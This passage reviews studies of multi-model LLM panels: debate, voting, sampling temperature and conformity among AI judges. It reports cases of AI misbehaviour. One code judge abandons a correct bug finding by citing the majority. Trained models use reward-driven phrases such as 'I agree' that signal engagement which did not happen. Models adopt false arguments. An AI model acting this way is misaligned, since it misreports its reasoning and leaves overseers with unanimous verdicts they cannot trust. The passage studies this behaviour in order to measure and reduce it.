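The release decision involves facts that someone can check, but a city choosing a housing policy also has to weigh values, and unanimity there can hide a real conflict. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, built an "AI Council" to keep such conflicts visible. Three models each argue for one policy option. Seven evaluators then read the arguments and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator's prompt assigns it a value, such as security, simplicity or a willingness to take risks.

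Sela compared councils in which the small model Mistral-7B played every role with councils in which each evaluator ran on a different small model. To measure how far the evaluators' first choices coincide, let m be the number of votes for the most popular option. Seven votes spread evenly over three options would give each 7/3, so

first-choice concentration = (m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

A unanimous council scores 100%, and the most even split possible, 3-2-2, scores 14.3%. (Sela's printed formula rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the reported values match the unrounded version.) The table gives the average concentration, with the corresponding number of votes for the top option in brackets.

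| Question | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| When to remove children from their families | 70.9% (5.6 votes) | 46.1% (4.5 votes) |
| How to make city housing affordable | 46.0% (4.5 votes) | 22.9% (3.4 votes) |

On child welfare, the extra dissent rarely changed the outcome. The option that offered families the most support won all 25 runs with single-model councils and 32 of 35 with seven-model councils. On housing, the single-model councils chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 ended in a tie.

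Lower concentration doesn't prove that the evaluators represented their values better. If seven evaluators picked housing policies at random, the average concentration would be 28.8%, which is higher than the 22.9% that Sela measured. The votes weren't random, since the evaluators for performance and risk-taking each chose deregulation in 74% of runs. But some of the disagreement seems to come from the models' own leanings. Mistral-7B favored public housing when it played every role. It also chose public housing in 91% of runs as the pragmatist in the mixed council, so its vote there may reflect the model's own leaning more than pragmatism.

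Three of the seven evaluators had the same value, security, but still diverged. One consistently favored established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela also matched models to roles by testing which model used the most words typical of each value. The models that argued for the options changed along with the evaluators, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effects of the matching and the new arguments.

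To check the evaluators' reasons, Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value, without seeing the evaluator's ranking. Sela then looked at pairs of values that should conflict, such as security and risk-taking. In both scenarios, only 34.3% of these pairs had evaluators who disagreed and both reasoned from their assigned values. Filtering for genuine reasons can protect dissent or remove it. Giving more weight to evaluators with higher scores reduced concentration to 40.8% in the child welfare scenario but raised it to 26.6% in the housing scenario, because the two highest-scoring values both favored deregulation.

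### Dissent that a vote throws away

A mixed panel can disagree more without making better decisions, because a majority vote improves only if the members' errors fall on different questions. Suppose three members answer ten yes-or-no questions and each gets seven right. Their errors could be arranged in several ways:

| Where the errors fall | Questions with a dissenter | Right majorities |
|---|---|---|
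| All three members miss the same three questions | 0 | 7 |
| Two members miss each of four questions, and one misses a fifth | 5 | 6 |
| Each member misses three questions that the others get right | 9 | 10 |

The panel with five split questions has more dissent than the one that always agrees, but its vote is less accurate. On four of the five, the vote discards the lone dissenter's correct answer. Majorities also discarded correct answers in the debates that Nilayam and colleagues studied. If a question had counted as correct whenever at least one panel member was right, the panel would have scored 4.7 to 23.0 points higher than its best majority did.

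Disagreement about values is useful to the people deciding even if nobody can say which side is right, while disagreement about facts helps when someone investigates it. In the example, an engineer who checked the five split questions would correct all four wrong majorities, but would have no reason to check any answers from the panel that always agrees.

In Kohli's panel of nine, the majority vote was right on 63.1% of the questions where the judges disagreed and 90.9% of those where they were unanimous. Checking every split question would have caught about 251 of the 280 wrong majorities, but it would have meant checking 681 of the 1,000 questions and would have missed the 29 unanimous mistakes.

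## Sampling temperature and panels of one model

A company that has access to only one model can't build a mixed panel, but it can raise the sampling temperature so that the copies answer less alike. More varied replies help only if they bring up faults that the other copies missed, and a higher temperature can vary a reply without doing that. Suppose a copy usually replies, "Approve, because the tests pass." A higher temperature may change

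- the wording: "All the tests succeeded, so I approve"
- the reasoning path: "Approve, because the change affects only one table"
- the answer: "Hold, because nobody can reverse the database change"

Only a change of answer can affect a vote. A person who reads the replies can also benefit from a new line of reasoning, because it may contain a claim to check. New wording alone adds nothing, though it can make a panel look more varied than it is.

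### A shared bias at low temperature

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) varied the temperature in two kinds of debate among copies of one model. In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed a diversified portfolio of five assets for $10,000, then revised it over several rounds after reading the others' proposals. The measure of bias was the share of the money in US assets. In the second, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 chose the better of two answers, one from each model, and the measure was how often the copies preferred their own model's answer.

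At a temperature of 0.1, a modest initial bias came to be shared by the panel within a round or two, while panels at 0.8 and 1.4 were less likely to settle on it. Temperatures below 0.5 also lowered performance, measured as agreement with human raters for the judges and as returns above a global index fund for the investors.

These measures have weaknesses. US companies make up well over half of the world's stock market by value, so an unbiased portfolio would still hold many of them. The returns cover only five weeks, which Okawa acknowledges is short. When copies of GPT-4 prefer GPT-4's answers, they may be right, because GPT-4 is the stronger model. GPT-3.5's preference for its own answers is better evidence of bias.

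### How a small lean grows

Okawa explains the results with a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors while heat disturbs the order. In the debate version, each member gives one of two answers, coded as +1 and −1, and m(t) is the average answer after round t. An average of 1 means that everyone answered +1, and 0 means an even split. In a large panel, the next average is

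m(t+1) = tanh[(J × m(t) + h) / T]

- J × m(t) is the pull of the other members. It grows with their lean, m(t), and with J, the strength of conformity.
- h is each member's own preference, which would be there without any peers.
- T is the noise, for which Okawa uses the sampling temperature.
- tanh is a function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

The tanh follows from the formula for sampling temperature. If the answers +1 and −1 have the scores s and −s, the average answer is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1:

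(e^(s/T) − e^(−s/T)) / (e^(s/T) + e^(−s/T)) = tanh(s/T)

Suppose J is 1, h is 0.05 and the panel starts with an average of 0.1, so that 55% of members favor +1. The next average is tanh(0.15 / 0.5), or 0.29, at a temperature of 0.5 and tanh(0.15 / 2), or 0.07, at a temperature of 2.

| Temperature | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
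| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At the lower temperature, 98% of members end up with the same answer, while at the higher one the panel stays close to an even split. Because tanh(x) is close to x when x is small, each round multiplies a small lean by about J / T and adds h / T. When J / T is above 1, this multiplication makes a small lean grow each round.

The panel can also settle on the answer its members slightly disfavor. If it starts at −0.2 with the same preference of 0.05, it moves to −0.95 at a temperature of 0.5. In a panel of ten, −0.2 means six members happened to give the other answer in the blind round, which is common when preferences are weak. Okawa therefore adds a random term for small panels, which turns the sharp threshold into a gradual change.

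In controlled tests, copies of one model chose between the symbols O and I, or assigned a task to either Jane or John. Neither choice had a right answer, and the copies saw one another's answers but no reasons. Okawa could favor an option by raising the score of its token. At low temperatures, even a small increase led to near-unanimity, as the equation predicts, while higher temperatures prevented it.

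### Where the analogy breaks down

The sampling temperature comes closest to T when a member's whole reply is one symbol. For a portfolio, the model writes an explanation and a list of assets, and the sampling temperature affects every token in them. Raising it can therefore change which answer is most common, even with no peers. In the equation, raising T with no peers can only bring the average closer to an even split.

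For example, suppose a copy can open its reply in four ways. Opening with the test results has a score of 2 and leads to "approve". The other three openings each have a score of 1 and lead to "hold". At a temperature of 0.5, the copy approves the release 71% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it approves only 35% of the time, because the other three openings together are now more likely than the first.

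Agreement at a low temperature also doesn't prove that members influenced one another. If J is 0, members ignore their peers, but the equation still gives an average answer of tanh(h / T). With a preference h of 0.05 and a temperature T of 0.05, the average is 0.76, so 88% of members would give the same answer without any debate. This matters for the GPT models because Okawa estimated a negative J for them when they chose between Jane and John. The portfolios did become more biased over the rounds, but Okawa doesn't report a control without peers, so some of that change may have come from members reconsidering their answers without peer influence.

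Okawa divides h into a preference for the right answer and a bias, and the noise from a higher T reduces the effect of both. Suppose the slight lean in the table is toward "hold" because the database change is dangerous. At a temperature of 2, only 52.5% of members would eventually favor holding the release, and a vote among 11 of them would reach the right answer about 57% of the time if they answered independently.

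### Mixing temperatures

The copies in a panel could also run at different temperatures. Okawa argues that this smooths the panel's response and makes a sudden shift to a biased consensus less likely. Okawa tested this by comparing panels whose copies all ran at 1.5 with panels that mixed temperatures from 1.4 to 1.6 for portfolios and from 1.3 to 1.7 for judging.

| | All at 1.5 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
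| Portfolios: bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
| Portfolios: return above the market, apparently in percentage points | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging: bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging: agreement with people | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four results favor mixing, but if the margins are standard errors, as they are in Okawa's charts, chance could explain every difference. The bias also remained high, with about nine-tenths of the money in US assets.

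The equation predicts almost no benefit from such a narrow mix. When J × m + h is 1, a panel at temperature 1.5 moves to an average of 0.583, and a panel split evenly among 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 moves to 0.584. If mixing did help, the cause was probably something other than this smoothing.

### More random answers, the same blind spots

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a panel's first answers more diverse by raising the temperature. They counted the distinct answers among five copies of Qwen-2.5-7B and measured average accuracy.

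| Temperature | Distinct answers among five | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 72.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.45 | 75.3% |
| 1.2 | 1.42 | 73.3% |

The first increase added some variety, but the second didn't. Zhu and colleagues explain that a higher temperature mainly changed the reasoning paths and the wording. Qwen often gave the same answer in another language, such as Chinese or Korean, and followed instructions less well. They tested only three temperatures and report no margins of error, so the small drop at 1.2 may be due to chance.

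Even when the answers do become more varied, a vote may hardly improve, because the copies still find the same questions hard. Suppose again that two-thirds of questions are easy and one-third are hard, and that raising the temperature changes a copy's accuracy as follows:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, easy questions | 95% | 80% |
| One copy, hard questions | 10% | 30% |
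| One copy, all questions | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Majority of five, all questions | 66.9% | 68.2% |

The errors are now much less correlated, so the five copies count as 2.6 effective votes instead of 1.3. But the majority vote gets only about one more question in 100 right, because most copies are still wrong on the hard questions.

Zhu and colleagues get different answers more directly, by sampling ten and then choosing five for the debate, with priority for answers that aren't yet in the set. If nine of the ten answers are "approve" and one is "hold", a random choice of five includes the "hold" only half the time, but this method always includes it. For Qwen, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91%, though part of that gain comes from sampling ten answers instead of five.

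Debates that began with these selected answers were more accurate than ordinary debates in 15 of 16 comparisons across two models. They were more accurate than a vote among five copies in 11 of the 16, but less accurate on the full MMLU set for both models. Zhu and colleagues don't report a vote among all ten candidates, which would be a fairer test of the debate. They found that ordinary debates with more varied first answers gained more accuracy, but the correlations were only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

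A separate method trained the models to state their confidence accurately and consider their peers' confidence. This gives right answers more influence if confident members are right more often, so the martingale argument no longer applies. Debates with this training beat the vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, though several leads were under one percentage point.

The training also shows how performative engagement can arise. At one stage, the models stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and gave only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding replies that contained expressions such as "I agree", "but I think", "convinced" and "skeptical". An auditor therefore can't treat these words in the trained models' transcripts as evidence that a peer's argument had any effect.

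### Ten copies at two temperatures

Bertalanič and Fortuna, whose panels of ten copies gained nothing from peers, also tested whether a higher temperature helped. In their main experiment, each copy answered at a temperature of 0.4 and then revised twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of all nine peers. In one control it revised alone, and in another it read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test the effect of a longer prompt. The math questions were school problems with unusually large numbers, and the exam questions covered subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the copies' vote in every condition except the single answer, which involved no vote.

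| | Single answer | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, math | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

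Debate was significantly less accurate than the better control for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. Ministral did especially badly in the math debates, where copies with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Qwen copies did better on math after reading reasoning about unrelated problems than after reading their peers' work on the actual problem. The unrelated reasoning may have included useful examples of arithmetic, so it wasn't necessarily pure noise.

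A single copy allowed to write more sometimes scored higher than the whole panel. When Bertalanič and Fortuna told one copy of Qwen to work carefully and check its answer, it scored 66.7% on the exam questions, using 619 tokens per question. The debate scored 60.7% and used 17,401 tokens per question. But on math, the single copy scored 43.5%, well below the debate.

They then repeated the experiment with Qwen at a temperature of 0.7. Agreement in the table is the average percentage of copies that gave the most common answer.

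| | Math, 0.4 | Math, 0.7 | Exams, 0.4 | Exams, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the blind round | 58.4 | 49.5 | 87.2 | 84.1 |
| At least one copy right in the blind round | 39.7 | 43.7 | 75.3 | 80.3 |
| Agreement after debate | 83.5 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.2 |
| Accuracy after debate | 58.8 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 61.7 |
| Accuracy after revising alone | 61.0 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |

On math, the higher temperature lowered initial agreement by 8.9 points, but only one point of that difference remained after the debate, and accuracy barely improved. On the exam questions, agreement rose by about three points during the debate at both temperatures, so the difference remained. At the higher temperature, more panels started these questions with at least one right answer, but their final accuracy barely improved. The higher temperature also seems to have hurt copies that revised alone on the exam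 questions, which left debate slightly ahead by a margin that chance could explain.

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that a higher temperature amplifies conformity, but their figures support this only for math, where the rate at which copies gave their peers' most common answer rose from 73.4% to 76.8%. On the exam questions, it fell from 85.5% to 80.9%. The rate also seems to include copies that already held that answer. In the control with unrelated problems, copies matched their peers' most common letter about a quarter of the time, as they would by chance with four options. Qwen's agreement in the blind round was 87.2%, so its rate could be near 85.5% even if no copy changed its answer. An auditor should therefore count only switches to a peer's answer and compare them with a control without peers.

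In Okawa's equation, the pull of peers in a small panel is proportional to the number of peers that each member reads, so reading two instead of nine should reduce that pull by more than three-quarters. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made this change at a temperature of 0.4, agreement after debate fell from 83.5% to 78.4% on math and from 90.1% to 81.6% on the exam questions. Agreement fell, as the theory predicts, but most of it remained. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on math and stayed the same on the exams.

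### Using the variety before a vote discards it

To create variety, Nilayam and colleagues gave copies of one model different prompts, temperatures (0, 0.3 and 0.7) and random seeds (the numbers that set the random draws). On hard math problems, the copies' first answers complemented one another more, but the panel's consensus didn't become more accurate. Because all three changed together, the result can't show how much of the variety came from temperature.

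Temperature can also change during an exchange. In *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*, Abdali and colleagues (2025) have one model state a proposition, oppose it and combine the two sides in a synthesis. They lower the temperature over time, so that the model explores widely at first and refines its ideas later, and they compare this with a fixed temperature. Several models then vote on whether the ideas are new and valid. The vote measures those models' opinions, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes. It doesn't test whether the exchange leads to better decisions.

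Variety may be worth more in a panel of critics than in a vote. Suppose each copy of the model mentions the database problem in 2% of its replies at a low temperature and 10% at a high one. The chance that at least one of five copies mentions it then rises from 10% to 41%. A majority vote would almost always discard the warning at either temperature, but an engineer who reads all five replies could check it.

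The higher temperature may also produce more false alarms, and the company can measure both effects on past releases. At each temperature, engineers would count the different faults the copies report and how many of them are real. Five differently worded warnings about the same table would count as one fault.

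## Seven judges of computer code that became unanimous in one round

Disagreement within a panel can help a company decide which cases an engineer should check. Debate might remove that disagreement without improving the decisions. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how fast disagreement disappears when seven models judge computer code.

Seven judges, each from a different provider, judged whether each of 600 solutions to short programming problems was correct. Other models had written the solutions. Shu determined the right verdicts by running the solutions through a full set of tests, whose results the judges never saw. The judges gave verdicts in one blind round and then in three debate rounds. In each debate round, a judge read the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, then gave its own verdict again. The messages were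 anonymous and in random order, so no judge could defer to a particular model.

Shu dropped a solution from later rounds if a program couldn't find a verdict in one of the seven responses. The table covers the 291 solutions that remained through every round.

| | Blind round | Debate round 1 | Debate round 2 | Debate round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
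| Votes of 4 to 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges' verdicts that changed | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Majority right | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The first of three debate rounds produced 93% of the rise in unanimity. Over all three rounds, the majority verdict changed from wrong to right on two solutions and never from right to wrong, a gain that chance could easily explain.

Before the debate, the panel was wrong on 24 solutions, and only 8 of those verdicts were unanimous. Afterwards, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously. One judge correctly found a bug in the blind round but later dropped the finding, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". This is a clear case of staged agreement because the judge cited the vote instead of the code.

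Shu concludes that the debate removed a warning, since the judges had split on two-thirds of the solutions they got wrong. But dissent was a weak warning on these 291 solutions, because the judges had also split on most of the ones they got right. Split verdicts were wrong 9% of the time and unanimous ones 7%. Dissent was more useful in the full set of 600, where the majority was wrong in 35% of the 4–3 votes and 14.5% of the others.

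### What made the judges agree

The judges could have converged because they noticed their own mistakes, copied the majority or followed a good argument. To separate these causes, Shu reran the first debate round several times from the same blind verdicts, changing what the judges saw. For 280 solutions, all seven verdicts were readable in every version.

| What each judge saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts out of 280 | Share of the rise under full debate |
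|---|---|---|
| (Blind round) | 121 | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 219 | 69.0% |
| Nothing from peers | 234 | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 251 | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 263 | 100% |

In the no-peer control, Shu asked each judge to take a second careful look. The judges couldn't see one another's verdicts, yet they became unanimous on 113 more solutions. Unanimity can increase this way simply because each judge becomes more accurate. If seven judges are each right 88% of the time, independently, all seven are right in 41% of cases. If a second look raises each judge to 97.5%, all seven are right in 84%. Such agreement is better evidence than agreement among judges who have read one another's verdicts, because the judges can't have copied one another. But judges with the same blind spot can still separately make the same mistake.

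In another experiment, Batra and colleagues ran 12-round debates among three copies of one model. Of the panels that began in disagreement, 94% to 99% ended unanimous after debate, compared with about 36% when the copies revised alone. Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from, and most of the remaining solutions were easy, which probably made agreement more likely.

The labels-only control adds the peers' real verdicts but not their reasons. It produced 17 more unanimous verdicts than the second look alone. Shu reports that 96.3% of the verdicts that changed in the real debate moved toward the majority the judges were shown. With only two options, a dissenter that changes its verdict joins the majority whatever its reason, so this figure doesn't prove conformity. Judges changed about as many verdicts without peers, and many of those changes must have gone toward a majority they couldn't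 see.

The random-label control tests whether judges follow verdicts that carry no information about the code. Shu drew each fake verdict at random, with an 82% chance of "correct" to match the real blind verdicts, and attached a stock sentence as its reason. On a slightly larger set of 303 solutions, 89.5% of the changed verdicts moved toward the fake majority. This result is also hard to interpret, because with six such labels the majority is "correct" about 92% of the time and "incorrect" about 1% of the time. Following the fake majority therefore nearly always meant changing from "incorrect" to "correct", and judges may drift that way on their own because most of the solutions are correct. Labels that were "correct" half the time would be a clearer test. Still, the panel reached 15 fewer unanimous verdicts with the fake labels than with no labels, so the labels probably influenced some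 judges.

The judges differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. In the first debate round, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The seven judges ranked in almost the same order when random labels replaced their peers' verdicts. A company could therefore use made-up peer verdicts to look for unstable judges before assembling a panel, although this test can't distinguish a model that follows its peers from one that is inconsistent.

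Full debate, which adds the peers' reasons to their labels, made the panel unanimous on 18 solutions where labels alone did not. The reverse happened on 6 others. The net gain of 12 solutions is 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Part of this gain could come from the longer message rather than its arguments. Shu did not control for length, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did with reasoning about unrelated problems.

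The labels reduced the number of solutions with split verdicts from 46 to 29, and the reasons reduced it to 17. The reasons resolved only 12 splits, but they may matter more than that makes it seem, because fewer splits were left to resolve. Each step removed around two-fifths of the remaining splits.

Batra and colleagues used a more sensitive measure and found that reasons had a larger effect. They calculated the odds that a model would choose a disagreeing peer's answer over its own previous one. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only peers' answers multiplied these odds by about 1.8 compared with a message containing no peer responses, and seeing peers' reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. But a peer's reasoning can reveal its answer, so the second figure may include some copying.

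### The same separation on exam questions

Hao and colleagues used a similar design with five copies of GPT-4o. They asked each copy to reconsider 1,040 exam questions on which the panel had disagreed, under three conditions. The prompt included only the copy's own earlier answer, all five copies' answers, or all five answers and the other copies' reasoning, and was otherwise the same.

The next table compares the two experiments. Each row adds one kind of information, so the differences between rows estimate the effects of reconsidering, seeing peers' answers and seeing their reasons.

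| | Code: unanimous verdicts out of 280 | Exams: answers that changed | Exams: members right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind round | 121 | – | 36.9% |
| Second look alone | 234 | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| With peers' answers | 251 | 46.8% | 44.5% |
| With peers' answers and reasons | 263 | 50.6% | 45.9% |

Reconsidering alone had the largest effect in every column, and the reasons had the smallest. How often a model changes its answers without peers depends on how the request is worded. In a separate test on hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they asked it to reconsider. A no-peer control is therefore useful only if its instruction matches the one in the debate.

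The totals also combine two opposite effects, because seeing peers' answers can lead a member to change its answer or keep an unstable member from changing. After seeing their peers' answers, members changed 1,094 answers that they had kept when reconsidering alone, but kept 581 that they had changed when alone. For Qwen3-Plus, seeing peers' answers reduced the overall rate of change from 74% to 48%.

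Hao and colleagues therefore sorted the 5,200 individual answers by whether they changed in each of the three conditions. Of these, 1,923 changed when the member reconsidered alone. Among the other 3,277, members adopted a peer's answer in 960 cases (29.3%) after seeing their peers' answers. In 487 more cases, they did so only after also seeing the reasons.

Some of the 960 adoptions may still be due to chance, because an answer that stays the same once without peers may still change the next time. Suppose half of the answers never change without peers, and the other half change 74% of the time. Then 37% would change on the first look, as in the experiment, but 15% of the answers that didn't change would do so on a second look without peers. Running the no-peer control several times would show how much of the 29.3% is left after subtracting such changes.

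### Adopting right and wrong answers

A member that adopts a peer's answer isn't necessarily making a mistake:

| When the answer changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasons | 146 | 166 | 175 |

A third of the adoptions in the second row left the member still wrong. Many members had no right answer to adopt, since 891 of the 1,811 wrong answers that were stable without peers came from panels where none of the other four members was right.

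When a right answer was available, members were more likely to switch to it than to a wrong one. Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers shared the member's own answer and found that, after seeing only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong members switched to a right answer, while 24.4% of the right members switched to a wrong one. Choi and colleagues' mathematical model assumes no such advantage for right answers. The advantage could arise because members hold wrong answers less firmly.

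The number of correct peers also mattered a great deal. In a further test, Hao and colleagues showed four invented peer answers, without reasons, to 250 members whose own answers were wrong. When one peer was right and the other three shared a wrong answer, 14.0% of the members ended up right. With two right peers the figure was 61.2%, and with three it was 89.2%. The lone engineer's warning about the payment app's database would persuade few members of such a panel if it were just the word "hold", without reasons.

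A written reason can persuade a model even when it contains no argument. Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer from one peer in 500 cases, chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64.4% of the time. That rose to 78.2% when the peer added empty text, such as a claim that the option fitted the overall context, and to 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the bare answer 20.0% of the time, the answer with empty text 11.8% of the time, and the answer with a false argument 37.2% of the time. The false argument misled both models most often, and neither reliably detected that it was wrong.

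Hao and colleagues then tried to stop members from giving up right answers for wrong ones. They used information from the blind round, such as how many peers disagreed with a member, to predict which members would adopt a peer's answer. They told the most susceptible fifth to switch only if those members could identify a concrete reason. In this group, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points. Accuracy did not clearly change.

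Individual judges' gains can also disappear in a majority vote. In the earlier comparison of debate and voting, this panel's majority did no better after full debate than after the judges reconsidered alone, although debate cost more. But in the follow-up by Li and colleagues, debate beat private revision in all 12 settings when each decision was scored as simply right or wrong.

### One test result against seven votes

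Shu also tried adding outside evidence to the vote. For each solution, Shu ran a fixed fifth of the tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result, pass or fail.

Replacing one vote can change a seven-member decision only if the split is 4 to 3. Suppose five judges accept a faulty solution and two reject it. If a failed test replaces one of the five, the vote is 4 to 3 and the panel still accepts the solution. If only four had accepted it, replacing one of them would turn the vote to 3 to 4, and the panel would reject it. The possible benefit is therefore

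change in accuracy = Pr(4–3 vote) × [Pr(fix, given a 4–3 vote) − Pr(spoil, given a 4–3 vote)]

Shu replaced each of the seven judges' votes in turn with the test result on all 291 solutions, which gives 2,037 trials per round. In the blind round, this changed the decision in eight trials, always for the better. The eight trials came from two solutions that four judges had got wrong, so replacing any one of those four votes corrected the decision. After the first debate round, the replacements changed no decisions, although two 4–3 votes remained. From the second round on, no votes were split 4–3, so even a perfect test could not have changed a decision by replacing one vote.

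Shu advises consulting the test before the judges take a second look or see one another's verdicts. A company can also save the blind votes, which still record the disagreement that the debate removes from the final vote, and use them later to choose which cases to check.

Counting a test as one vote among seven is a poor use of it, because a solution that fails a valid test is faulty however many judges accept it. In the blind round, the panel was wrong on about 18% of the original 600 solutions. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a perfect test would have raised the panel's accuracy by only about three percentage points, because most of the errors were not 4–3 votes. For the payment app, a failed attempt to reverse the database change should stop the release even if all seven models approve.

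Shu tried letting the test result overrule the vote. Applied only to close votes taken before the debate, this rule corrected two wrong decisions and overturned no correct ones. Applied to all votes after the debate, it corrected one wrong decision and overturned two correct ones. A pass on the sampled tests is less reliable than a failure, because a solution that fails a sampled test also fails the full set. Both new mistakes must therefore have come from faulty code that passed the sample.

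If the unrestricted rule acted whenever the test and the vote conflicted, these figures also imply that the test agreed with the panel on 21 of the panel's 22 remaining errors. Even someone who knew which verdicts were wrong could then have corrected only one with this test. Losing the judges' disagreement matters when checking is expensive and a company must choose which cases to check, but here a more complete set of tests would have helped more.

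### The contested solutions that dropped out

The solutions that Shu had to drop had divided the judges more often than the rest. In the first debate round, Shu dropped 277 of the 600 because at least one judge's verdict was unreadable. Of these, 31.1% had a 4–3 vote in the blind round, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The majority in the blind round was right on 70.8% of the dropped solutions and 92.0% of the others. By the end, Shu had dropped 88 of the 98 solutions with 4–3 votes.

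Shu avoids one error this could cause by comparing the same solutions across rounds. Comparing the 25.0% unanimity of all 600 blind votes with the 93.8% for solutions that remained after the first debate round would have overstated the rise by about 13 points. But no comparison can show whether debate helped, harmed or left disagreement intact in the missing cases, where the judges were most divided and a company would most want a panel.

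One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 early losses. Shu repeated the analysis without this judge and found that unanimity among the other six rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. But this check covers 298 solutions, only seven more than before, so about half of the original set is still missing.

Two more runs of the real debate produced nearly the same rate of unanimity after one round, 94.0% and 95.3%. In a smaller study of 141 math problems, unanimity also rose, from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven. All of these debates used short excerpts of reasoning and a sampling temperature of 0. Batra and colleagues found the same problem with longer messages and other subjects. In the three models they tested, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after the same number of rounds working alone.

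### Overturning a majority after the debate

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover correct answers that a majority had outvoted. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six sets and debated each one for two rounds. The final vote was 2 to 1 on 686 questions (39%), and the outvoted model was right on 175 of them. Siding with it in those 175 cases would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

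Far more disagreement survived here than among Shu's judges, so debate doesn't always erase dissent within a round or two. One reason may be that members were prompted not to change an answer just because others disagreed, and to state whether and why they had changed. Nobody has run Shu's panel with these prompts to find out how much they matter. Another possible reason is that many questions had more than two options.

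He and colleagues compared two ways to decide when to side with the minority. In the first, GPT-4o read the whole debate and chose an answer by the quality of the reasoning. The second was a trained rule. A program described each debate with 22 features, such as how often members changed position and how often they endorsed each side's reasoning. A set of decision trees, trained on other debates with known outcomes, used these features to estimate the probability that the minority was right. The rule overturned the majority only when this probability exceeded a high threshold.

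| | Right decisions to overturn | Wrong decisions to overturn | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Trained rule | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

The arbiter found more of the outvoted right answers, but it also overturned far more majorities that it should have left alone. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. Much of it can be explained by the starting numbers, because the majorities to leave alone were nearly three times as numerous as those to overturn. To break even, an arbiter therefore had to overturn the majorities it should at a rate at least 2.9 times its rate for the rest. GPT-4o could tell them apart to some extent, overturning 40% of the majorities it should have and 18% of the rest, but that is a ratio of only 2.2. The trained rule's ratio was nearly 13.

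Caution may therefore matter more than whether the adjudicator is a language model. He and colleagues set the rule's threshold to protect correct majorities, while GPT-4o had to pick an answer in every case. They didn't test an arbiter that overturns a majority only when it is very confident. The trained rule also depends partly on GPT-4o, which grades the arguments to produce eight of its features. Without those eight, the rule correctly overturned 32 majorities and wrongly overturned 7, so most of its gain came from the record of who changed position and who endorsed whom.

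The 1.71-point gain is probably an overestimate. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each question set, using the same predictions they measured success on, and one set had only 33 split votes. With the best single threshold for all six sets, the gain was 1.08 points. A company would also need many past debates with known outcomes to train such a rule.

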